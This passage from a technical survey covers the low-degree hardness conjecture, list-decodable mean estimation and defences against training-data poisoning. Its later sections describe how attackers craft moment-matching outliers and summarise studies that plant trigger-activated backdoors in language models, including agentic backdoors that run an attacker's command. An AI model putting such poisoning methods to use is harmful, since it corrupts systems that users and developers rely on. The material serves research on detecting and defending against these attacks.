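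*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) refuted the original polynomial-time form of the conjecture. For any fixed r ≥ 3, it constructs symmetric random networks in which every set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) links is distributed exactly like independent fair coin flips. Yet a test that runs in time O(n²), proportional to the size of the input, recognises these networks even after a small constant share of the links has been randomised.

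In Mao's construction, each vertex has a hidden string of bits. For any fixed vertex, its link to each other vertex is a polynomial of degree at most r in that other vertex's hidden string, with arithmetic modulo 2.

1. Choose a few multiples of log n vertices as anchors, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the other vertices, record as a column of bits which anchors it is linked to.
3. Extend each column by multiplying together every small set of its bits.
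4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether the extended columns are linearly dependent modulo 2.

For a random network, the columns are almost always linearly independent. In the planted network, every extended entry is still a polynomial of limited degree in the hidden string, so the columns lie in a space whose dimension is smaller than the number of columns. Gaussian elimination works despite the noise because each column depends on so few links. With a million vertices, a column has a little over 40 bits before extension, and if 1% of links are replaced at random, about two-thirds of the columns are unaffected, which is enough to create a linear dependence.

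Both counterexamples have Gaussian versions, in which the sign of each entry stores one bit and its magnitude is random. Adding a little Gaussian noise changes few signs, but rotating the data would mix the entries and destroy the code. Since the hidden-direction problem looks the same after any rotation, it has no special coordinates in which to store bits, and neither attack has an obvious counterpart there. This is an inference from how the attacks work, and neither paper proves that requiring rotational symmetry would make the conjecture true.

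Without independent entries, symmetry under rotations is not enough to infer hardness from the failure of low-degree polynomials. Buhai and colleagues give a second example, a random matrix whose distribution does not change under rotation. They choose its eigenvalues so that polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) detect nothing, while the largest eigenvalue gives the answer even with noise. The entries of their null matrix are slightly dependent. In list-decoding, the null data are independent Gaussians, so the eigenvalues cannot be chosen in this way.

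### Low-dimensional subspaces and hyperplanes

*Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, COLT 2026) gives a counterexample in which the task is to detect whether a small share of the data lies in a subspace of very low dimension. The counterexample involves no codes, so it avoids the objection that codes may look too contrived to reveal much about statistics.

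In the simplest case, the subspace is just the origin. Under the null hypothesis, each data point is λg, where g is a standard Gaussian vector and λ is drawn independently from N(0, 1). In the planted data, a share α = n^(−c) of the points is zero. Among n^c·log n points, about log n are at the origin, so a learner can distinguish the planted data from the null by checking for such points. Yet the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to degrees of order n^c/log n.

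Polynomials fail because the lengths of the null points vary widely. For any polynomial of degree D in one data point, the value at the origin is within O(√D) standard deviations of the average. If a test sums one such value for each of N points, the points at the origin therefore shift the total by at most about α√(ND) standard deviations, which is bounded for the N and D above.

Polynomials could easily detect the same points if the null were a standard Gaussian. Suppose n = 100, N = 500 and α = 1/100, so about five points are at the origin. The sum of (‖x‖² − n)² over all points then exceeds its null average by about 7.5 standard deviations, because nearly all Gaussian points in high dimension have length close to √n. The list-decoding instance has this Gaussian null, so its lower bound does not come from the weakness that Jia and Vijayaraghavan exploit.

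A single statistical query that measures the share of points very close to the origin also solves this simplest case. SQ and low-degree bounds that agree are therefore better evidence of hardness than a low-degree bound alone, although discrete hidden directions show that both can be wrong about the same problem.

In the harder case, the hidden structure is a line through the origin instead of a point. A share α of the data lies on this line, and the other points follow a distribution chosen so that the first k moments match exactly, where k is √(log n/log log n) up to a constant factor. The learner can solve the problem by checking pairs of points, because two points on the line are exactly parallel or opposite, while two random points in high dimension are almost perpendicular. With α = 1/100, one pair in 10,000 lies on the line. The method still works if an adversary moves every point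 by a small constant fraction of its length. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that SQ algorithms fail in this case, since each query uses only one data point at a time.

This is consistent with the 2024 SQ bound for hyperplanes, which covers data with a share α in an unknown subspace of dimension n − 1, because it takes n points to reveal a hyperplane through the origin but only two to reveal a line. In 100 dimensions, even if half the data lie in the hyperplane, the probability that 100 randomly chosen points all do is only about 10^(−30). Jia and Vijayaraghavan similarly contrast their problem, in which the data are unusual in nearly every direction, with hidden-direction problems, in which the data are unusual in just one. They describe hidden-direction problems as believed to be hard.

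The list-decoding instance is like the hyperplane in this respect. Its clean points have full Gaussian noise in all directions, so two of them are neither close together nor nearly parallel. The sum of j clean points has squared length of about jn + j²μ². For j standard Gaussian points, the squared length is about jn, with a standard deviation of about j√(2n). The excess, j²μ², reaches one standard deviation when j is √(2n)/μ². With n = 10,000 and μ = 2, that takes about 35 clean points. If one point in ten is clean, a random group of 35 is entirely clean with probability 10^(−35), so searching for small revealing groups is infeasible.

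The table compares the examples. "Independent entries" refers to the null distribution.

| Problem | Independent entries | Symmetry | Method tolerates noise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete hidden direction | Yes | Rotations | No | Polynomial |
| Network built from a code, 2025 | Yes | Relabelling | Yes | n^O(log n) |
| Matrix with designed eigenvalues, 2025 | No | Rotations | Yes | Polynomial |
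| Points on a hidden line, 2026 | No | Rotations | Yes | Polynomial |
| Network built from a code, 2026 | Yes | Relabelling | Yes | n² |
| List-decoding mixture matching k moments | Yes | Rotations | Yes | n^O(k) |

Only the last row combines independent entries, rotational symmetry and noise tolerance. A revised conjecture could require all three, and the known counterexamples would not refute it. But it would be fitted to past failures, and could still turn out to have counterexamples, as the original did.

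### What remains of the conjecture

Further examples do not meet all the original conditions. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for certain noisy systems of equations modulo 2 that appear exponentially hard based on low-degree predictions, but these systems lack the required symmetry. Mao concludes that any valid general conjecture needs an additional condition.

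Most researchers who use the method still treat it as a guide. Wein, who wrote the survey after the 2025 refutation, still expects the conjecture to hold for a broad class of problems. He says, however, that the class has proved difficult to define and that only years of attempted refutation can test a proposal. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (Li, April 2026), which appeared three months before Mao's result, acknowledges the 2025 counterexamples and again uses low-degree predictions to argue that several recovery problems are hard.

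Wein also argues that a threshold for noise-tolerant algorithms can be more meaningful than the true threshold. For example, Gaussian elimination solves a system of equations only when none of them is wrong. This argument suits list-decoding well, because a list-decoding algorithm has to withstand an adversary, but it does not apply to the newer counterexamples, whose algorithms tolerate noise.

Theorems now show that, for some problems, when low-degree polynomials fail, other tests fail too. *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) proves this for a string of n bits whose distribution stays the same however the bits are reordered. If low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the string from fair coin flips, then no test can once some noise is added to the string, even with unlimited time. Chen (2026), in *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection*,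 proves a similar result for patterns hidden in sparse random networks, if the patterns are sufficiently tree-like.

These theorems show that where low-degree polynomials fail, the noisy data contain no usable signal. They cannot extend to list-decoding in the same form, because list-decoding data do contain a signal, which is hard to find quickly. For Gaussian data, *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* proves a weaker result, ruling out only statistics built from symmetric polynomials of degree up to about log n/log log n.

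A full proof of any version of the conjecture would also resolve P versus NP. That problem was still open on 3 December 2026, when Lance Fortnow advised readers not to expect AI to settle it soon (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

### Evidence from cryptography

A reduction offers a different kind of evidence. It shows that any fast algorithm for one problem, whatever its design, would give a fast algorithm for a second problem that people have good reason to think is hard.

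Reductions for statistical problems usually start from the hidden clique problem. Wein calls such reductions perhaps the gold standard, but they mostly apply to problems with a similar structure. Hidden-direction problems are more closely related to learning with errors, a problem from cryptography. The task is to solve linear equations modulo some number when each equation contains a small random error, and many encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers depend on its difficulty. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced a continuous version in 2021, in which the data are Gaussian except along a secret direction, where they are concentrated in thin, equally spaced layers.

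If the layers have zero thickness, this is a discrete hidden-direction problem, which lattice reduction solves. Li notes that the noisy problem is hard if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum algorithms in the worst case, which is a standard cryptographic assumption. A fast algorithm for typical data sets would solve every instance of those lattice problems. This strongly supports the idea behind the noise condition, since a small amount of noise turns an easy hidden-direction problem into one as hard as those lattice problems.

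*Computational Complexity of Statistics* lists many hardness results based on lattice problems but gives no reduction to list-decodable mean estimation. The layered distribution does not directly provide one. A list-decoding instance must contain an α fraction of points that follow N(μ, 1) along the hidden direction, and these points would fill the gaps between thin layers. If the layers are thick enough to leave no gaps, the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian, even in the tail, where a shifted clean cluster would add excess mass.

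The two problems also differ in how hard they are supposed to be. The cryptographic assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. List-decoding has a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed clean share α, and the claim is only that the exponent in the running time must grow with log(1/α). A reduction could therefore establish hardness only if α shrank as n grew, or if the learner had too few data points for the known algorithm.

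Even with α = 1/n, list-decoding takes time n^O(log n), or 2^O(log² n). The best known algorithms for the relevant lattice problems take time exponential in the dimension of the lattice. A reduction from these problems to list-decoding would therefore have to start from lattices of dimension at most about log² n and encode them in data of dimension n, unless it also yielded a much faster lattice algorithm.

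## What the bounds imply for defending against data poisoning

Data poisoning is an attack on a learning system through its training data. The attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained system makes chosen mistakes or simply works badly. The lower bounds seem to support a bleak conclusion: when nearly all of the data are poisoned, efficient algorithms cannot recover what the clean data contain, so efficient defence fails. This conclusion rests on five premises:

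- The attacker controls most of the data.
- The clean data are Gaussian.
- The attacker knows the clean mean well enough to hide it.
- The defender uses an algorithm from one of the families that the bounds cover.
- The extra error is large enough to matter in practice.

It also combines two losses with different causes. When the clean share α is below one half, distant copies of the clean data force the defender to return a list, even with unlimited computation. If the list has 100 entries and the defender must deploy a single model, a random pick is right 1% of the time. The computational gap adds to this loss, but it is modest for moderate α. At α = 1/10, the error scale is 3.2 for methods that use only means and variances and 1.5 with unlimited computation.

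### Where attackers hold the majority

Online surveys often receive more fraudulent responses than real ones. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* reviews 13 studies in which 13% to 97% of responses were fraudulent. The pooled share was 61%, and fraud exceeded half in eight of the 13. A review of 90 studies, *Imposters, Bots, and Other Threats to Data Integrity in Online Research*, found estimates of fraud from about 1% to 99%. In the survey that *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* describes, 3,177 of 3,561 respondents were fraudulent. While the researchers recruited only online, 31 of 879 respondents were eligible, a clean share of 3.5%. Most of these fraudsters probably wanted a payment rather than a particular wrong result, so their answers need not resemble the worst case.

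Federated learning is another plausible setting. Many client devices each compute an update to a shared model from their own data, and a server combines the updates, often by averaging them. An attacker who registers enough fake clients can outnumber the honest ones. The server's task is then very close to list-decodable mean estimation, but the dimension n is the number of model parameters, which usually far exceeds the number of clients. Suppose a model has a million parameters, 100 of 1,000 clients are honest, and their updates vary like a standard Gaussian. Even if the server could identify the honest clients, its estimate would miss the mean by √(1,000,000/100) = 100 standard deviations. The server is limited by too little data rather than by the computational bounds.

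Text from the web is at the other extreme. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of a training corpus an attacker could reach by posting comments on other people's pages. About 3.4% of crawled pages had comment sections, 72% of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Together, these rates imply that an attacker could reach about 0.13% of pages. That is twice Wikipedia's share of the corpus they studied, but it leaves more than 99.8% of pages clean. The estimate comes from simulations with one filtering pipeline, not from comments posted on live sites.

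An attacker who controls a tiny share of the training data can still supply most of a small subset of it. Graf and colleagues note that text in a language that is rare on the web may be easier to saturate. In the extreme case, an attacker invents a phrase and writes every document that contains it. The clean share of those documents is then zero, so a list-decoder has nothing to recover.

### Clean data that are not Gaussian

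The computational gap depends on the thin tails of Gaussian data. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that if the defender knows only that the variance is bounded, a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve nearly the best possible error. The defender then loses more accuracy than with Gaussian data, but almost none of that loss comes from the restriction to polynomial-time algorithms.

The bounds limit any defence that guarantees a small error for a broad class of distributions that includes Gaussians, because such a defence would have to work on the hard instance too. This is true even if the defence is used on survey answers, images or text, which are not Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. A defence designed for one particular kind of non-Gaussian data is not subject to the bounds.

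### What the attacker has to know

An attacker can add distant copies of the clean data knowing only the data's shape, but to hide the clean mean, the attacker must also know where it is. The attacker would pick a decoy point at distance μ from the clean mean in a random direction v, then add points so that the whole data set resembles a Gaussian centred on the decoy.

If the attacker's estimate of the clean mean is wrong by a distance d, the outliers no longer balance the clean points exactly. When the mistake is perpendicular to v, as it nearly is for a random v in high dimension, the variance in some direction exceeds 1 by

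α·(d² + √(d⁴ + 4μ²d²))/2.

Suppose there are a million data points in 1,000 dimensions, 1% of them are clean, and μ = 2.3, the distance that the published construction allows for two matched moments. Sampling noise hides excess variance below about √(n/N) = 0.032. If d = 1, the excess is 0.029, so the defender cannot detect it in the covariance. If the attacker has seen only one clean example, d is about 32 and the excess is about 10, and its direction leads the defender to the clean points. The attacker has to average about 1,000 clean examples to bring d down to 1.

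In the standard model, the adversary can inspect the clean points, which removes this obstacle. The example has 10,000 clean points, which gives d ≈ 0.3. Collecting more data without raising the fraction of clean points does not expose such an attacker, because the attacker's error and the sampling noise both shrink like 1/√N. The assumption that the adversary sees the clean points is realistic for public text, which anyone can read, but less so for surveys, where a fraudster rarely sees the honest answers.

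### What the attack costs

Once the attacker knows the clean mean, generating the outliers takes very little computation. In the construction of Diakonikolas and colleagues, the outliers are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which the attacker finds by solving k + 1 linear equations once. To make an outlier, the attacker draws a Gaussian point and keeps it with a probability that depends only on its component along v. Because the outliers' density is at most twice the Gaussian's, the attacker keeps half of the points on average. A million outliers in 1,000 dimensions therefore take about two billion random numbers, which an ordinary computer can produce in about a minute.

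For each further moment they match, the attacker must satisfy one more equation, and an efficient defender needs about √n times as much data, or 32 times as much in 1,000 dimensions. Matching more moments also forces the attacker to place the decoy closer to the clean mean, so the attack does less damage. The attacker's main difficulty is probably the number of outliers needed, since at α = 1/100 they must get 99 into the data set for every clean point.

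Filtering points one at a time cannot undo the attack, since no single outlier stands out. Learning the attacker's method does not help much either, because the bounds already hold for a defender who knows everything except the direction v.

Filters for real training data have a comparable weakness. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined a service that feeds deliberately faulty text and code to the crawlers of AI companies. They found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for selecting training code, compared with 95.0% of real code. The pipeline checks a file's form, not whether its code is correct. This disguise is much cruder than matching moments, because a reader who understands the code can find the faults in a single file.

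### Information beyond the data points

Every known efficient list-decoder for Gaussian means uses methods that the bounds cover, and the evidence reviewed in the previous section gives no specific reason to expect a faster one. But the bounds apply to a defender who has only the data points, and real defenders usually know more.

*Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* used postcodes, map coordinates and internet addresses, as well as the pattern of survey answers, to identify fraud. Among the fraudulent respondents, 82% gave postcodes outside the study area, 48% had map coordinates that appeared more than 25 times, and 47% shared an internet address with another respondent. Without such checks, 569 participants would have counted as eligible, but only 228 were.

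One could treat these records as additional coordinates of each data point. The lower bounds would then apply only if the attacker had disguised these coordinates as carefully as the rest. Forging a plausible address or account history is often harder than drawing numbers from a Gaussian.

### When the extra error matters

An error of several standard deviations can be harmless or disastrous, depending on how the system uses the estimate. Suppose a system sorts new points into two groups whose true centres are 6 standard deviations apart. The second centre is known exactly. The system estimates the first from poisoned data and assigns each point to the nearer centre. With a perfect estimate, it misplaces 0.1% of the first group. The table shows the effect of errors directed away from the second centre, at the error scales for α = 1/100.

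| Method | Error scale | First group misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited computation | 2.1 | 2.6% |
| Four moments | 3.2 | 8% |
| Two moments | 10 | 98% |

A defender who checks only means and variances could therefore make a large error. The Gaussian outliers described earlier can hide a clean mean almost that far away, but they distort the third moment, so a slower but still polynomial-time algorithm can detect them. Most of the error in this example comes from using too simple an algorithm rather than from the barrier described by the lower bounds.

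The distances in the proofs are smaller still. At α = 1/100, the published construction with two matched moments puts the clean mean 2.3 standard deviations from the decoy. A system that mistook the decoy for the clean mean would misplace about 3% of the first group. With four matched moments, the distance falls to 0.4 standard deviations and the misplaced share to 0.3%. The computational gap becomes serious when the clean share is much smaller than 1/100, or when a small error in the mean has large consequences.

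### What trusted data buy

A defender who can verify some examples can get a single estimate instead of a list of candidates. The simplest way is to average the verified examples and ignore the rest of the data. The average of m verified examples in n dimensions is off from the true mean by about √(n/m), so getting the error down to 3 in 1,000 dimensions takes 1,000/9, or about 110, verified examples. This works no matter what fraction of the data is corrupted.

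Choosing from a list takes fewer points. To compare two candidates, Chen and colleagues project the trusted points onto the line through the candidates and check which side of the midpoint their average falls on. This selects the candidate nearer to the average of the trusted points, so the nearest candidate on the list wins every comparison.

The average itself may be far from the true mean, but most of its error is perpendicular to the line between any two candidates and does not affect the comparison. If the best candidate is within e of the true mean, a candidate at distance R beats it with at most the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds

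√m·(R − e)/2.

This expression does not include the dimension. With 100 candidates, a value of 3.72 keeps the total chance of a wrong choice below 1%. The table gives the number of trusted points needed for a final error of at most 3.

| Method | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the trusted points | 111 | 11,111 |
| Choose from 100 candidates, best within 2 | 56 | 56 |
| Choose from 100 candidates, best within 1 | 14 | 14 |
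| Choose from 1,000,000 candidates, best within 1 | 32 | 32 |

In 1,000 dimensions, a list greatly reduces the number of trusted points needed only if it is accurate. When α is small, guaranteeing a candidate within 1 of the mean requires more than a short list, but the longer lists of Chen and colleagues are enough. In 100,000 dimensions, even a mediocre list reduces the number of trusted points needed by a factor of about 200.

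Trusted points can also reveal an attack. If the clean mean is a distance μ from the mean of the whole data set, the squared distance between the trusted average and the overall mean is larger than expected by μ². With m trusted points in n dimensions, the sampling error of this squared distance is about √(2n)/m. In 1,000 dimensions with μ = 2.3, about 25 trusted points make the excess three times the sampling error, so the defender can detect the attack with far fewer trusted points than it takes to correct for it by averaging.

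However, a handful of trusted points does not make the candidates any easier to find. Charikar and colleagues observe that a method that needs m trusted points becomes a list-decoder when run on random groups of m untrusted points. About (1/α)^m runs are enough to include an entirely clean group. When m = ln n, which is about 7 in 1,000 dimensions, this is n^(ln(1/α)) runs. So a fast method that reached the optimal error with far fewer than ln n trusted points would give a list-decoder that beats the lower bounds.

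In federated learning, the server may hold trusted data. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs only two honest participants, the server and one client, and does not need to know how many clients are malicious. But *FedGuard* (2025) reports that defences based on trusted data become much less effective when clients' data differ greatly or when a very high percentage of clients are malicious. When honest clients' data differ, the theory's assumption that all clean points come from one distribution fails, and a small trusted sample may resemble some honest clients but not others.

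### Using structure and provenance

Without trusted data, the defender can collect more samples and accept a longer computation, or return a longer list with a more accurate best candidate. Reducing the dimension can help more. At α = 1/100, n^(ln(1/α)) is about 6 × 10^13 for 1,000 dimensions and 10^6 for 20. A defender who already knows a 20-dimensional subspace that contains the clean mean can project the data onto it and avoid most of the computation. The subspace has to come from another source, because finding it from the poisoned data is the hard part of the problem.

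Knowing which examples share a source also helps. *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case where a fraction α of the sources are honest and each honest source supplies at least about 1/α examples. In n dimensions, the algorithm needs about n/α² honest sources and returns O(1/α²) candidates. With 1,000 dimensions and one source in ten honest, it needs 100,000 honest sources with 10 examples each and returns about 100 candidates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

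*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) studies crowdsourced ratings in which each rater judges r random items as good or bad. For any group of r items, there are 2^r possible patterns of answers. If honest raters make no mistakes and make up more than 1/2^r of all raters, the true pattern accounts for more than 1/2^r of the ratings of that group. The learner can therefore discard every pattern with a share of 1/2^r or less. This always removes at least one pattern, because the 2^r shares sum to 1 and so cannot all exceed 1/2^r. Across all groups, the remaining patterns allow only a limited number of substantially different answers for the whole set of items, and a fixed number of verified items is enough to choose among them.

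With 10 items per rater, the algorithm works when just over 1 in 1,024 raters is honest. If honest raters are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold rises to 1 in 357. At the threshold, the attacker can make all rating patterns equally common, so the ratings contain no information. The algorithm needs more raters than the number of items raised to the power r, where r is the number of items per rater. For 1,000 items, that means more than a billion raters when r = 3 and more than 10^30 when r = 10. The number of verified items needed does not depend on the total number of items, but in the fast version of the algorithm it grows like 2^(2r).

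*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) uses as many raters as items and requires more ratings from each rater. The manager wants to select nearly all the good items, with bad items making up at most a share ε of the selection. If half of the items are good and ε = 0.1, the manager has to check about 200 items, however large the data set is. But if one rater in ten is honest, each rater has to supply about 20 million ratings. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, but they show that a workload can be independent of the size of the data set and still be impractical.

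Controlling where data come from can raise the share of clean data, which no algorithm can do. *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* reports that switching to local, non-digital recruitment brought in fewer responses but yielded 147 of the study's 228 eligible participants. Most of the remaining fraud came during short periods when the researchers also used Facebook. For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments without a login, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Website owners could require logins and limit the rate of posting.

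### Experiments on language models

An attacker can poison a large language model without controlling most of its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included a few poisoned documents. These documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In this case, the trigger was a certain phrase, after which the model produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

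For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads). An attacker would have needed about 600,000 times as much poisoned text to outnumber the clean text. Souly and colleagues also found that in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

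In robust mean estimation, corrupting such a small share of the data would do almost no harm, because the best achievable error is of the order of that share, here about two millionths of a standard deviation. But a backdoor leaves average behaviour almost unchanged and affects only inputs that the clean data do not contain, so an accurate estimate of the clean mean would not prevent it.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened some of these backdoors, but they did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that backdoors can survive it. They poisoned 0.1% of their models' initial training data, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer's command line. With the more effective of two kinds of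 trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion. With the other kind of trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and the largest ones scored 58.5% on general benchmarks after initial training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Some attacks still succeeded when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

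Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size for a different kind of poison, text that favoured one company over a rival, again at 0.1% of the training data. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning on clean data, the preference fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for an unpoisoned model. About 40% of the effect remained after this tuning in the smallest model, and less than 15% in the two largest. The experiments differ in the type of poison, the later training and the range of model sizes, so neither trend can be safely extrapolated to much larger models.

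Poisoned material is already reaching the collections developers use. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from three deployed anti-AI sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and one page in FineWeb, a published training data set. They did not show that these documents had changed any model.

No theorem on list-decoding covers the training of a neural network. The theorems concern one vector's distance from the truth, whereas a network must behave well on many kinds of input. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) come closer to addressing overall quality in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They measured how much worse language models predict clean text when a share ε of the training data is corrupted, and found that this damage grows roughly like ε^a, where a is not a whole number. They prove that if the training objective depended smoothly on ε around a well-behaved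 optimum, a would generally be 2, so reducing the poison tenfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold.

To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues solve a simplified regression problem in which rare examples carry much of the signal. The exponent depends on a parameter q, which describes how rare extreme examples are. It is q/(q + 2) when the number of data points is proportional to the dimension and 2 − 2/q when data are plentiful. For q = 3, a tenfold reduction in poison reduces the damage about fourfold in the first case and about twentyfold in the second. These exponents may not hold for real networks, because Halder and colleagues connect the model to neural networks only through an approximation to training and an assumption about its curvature.
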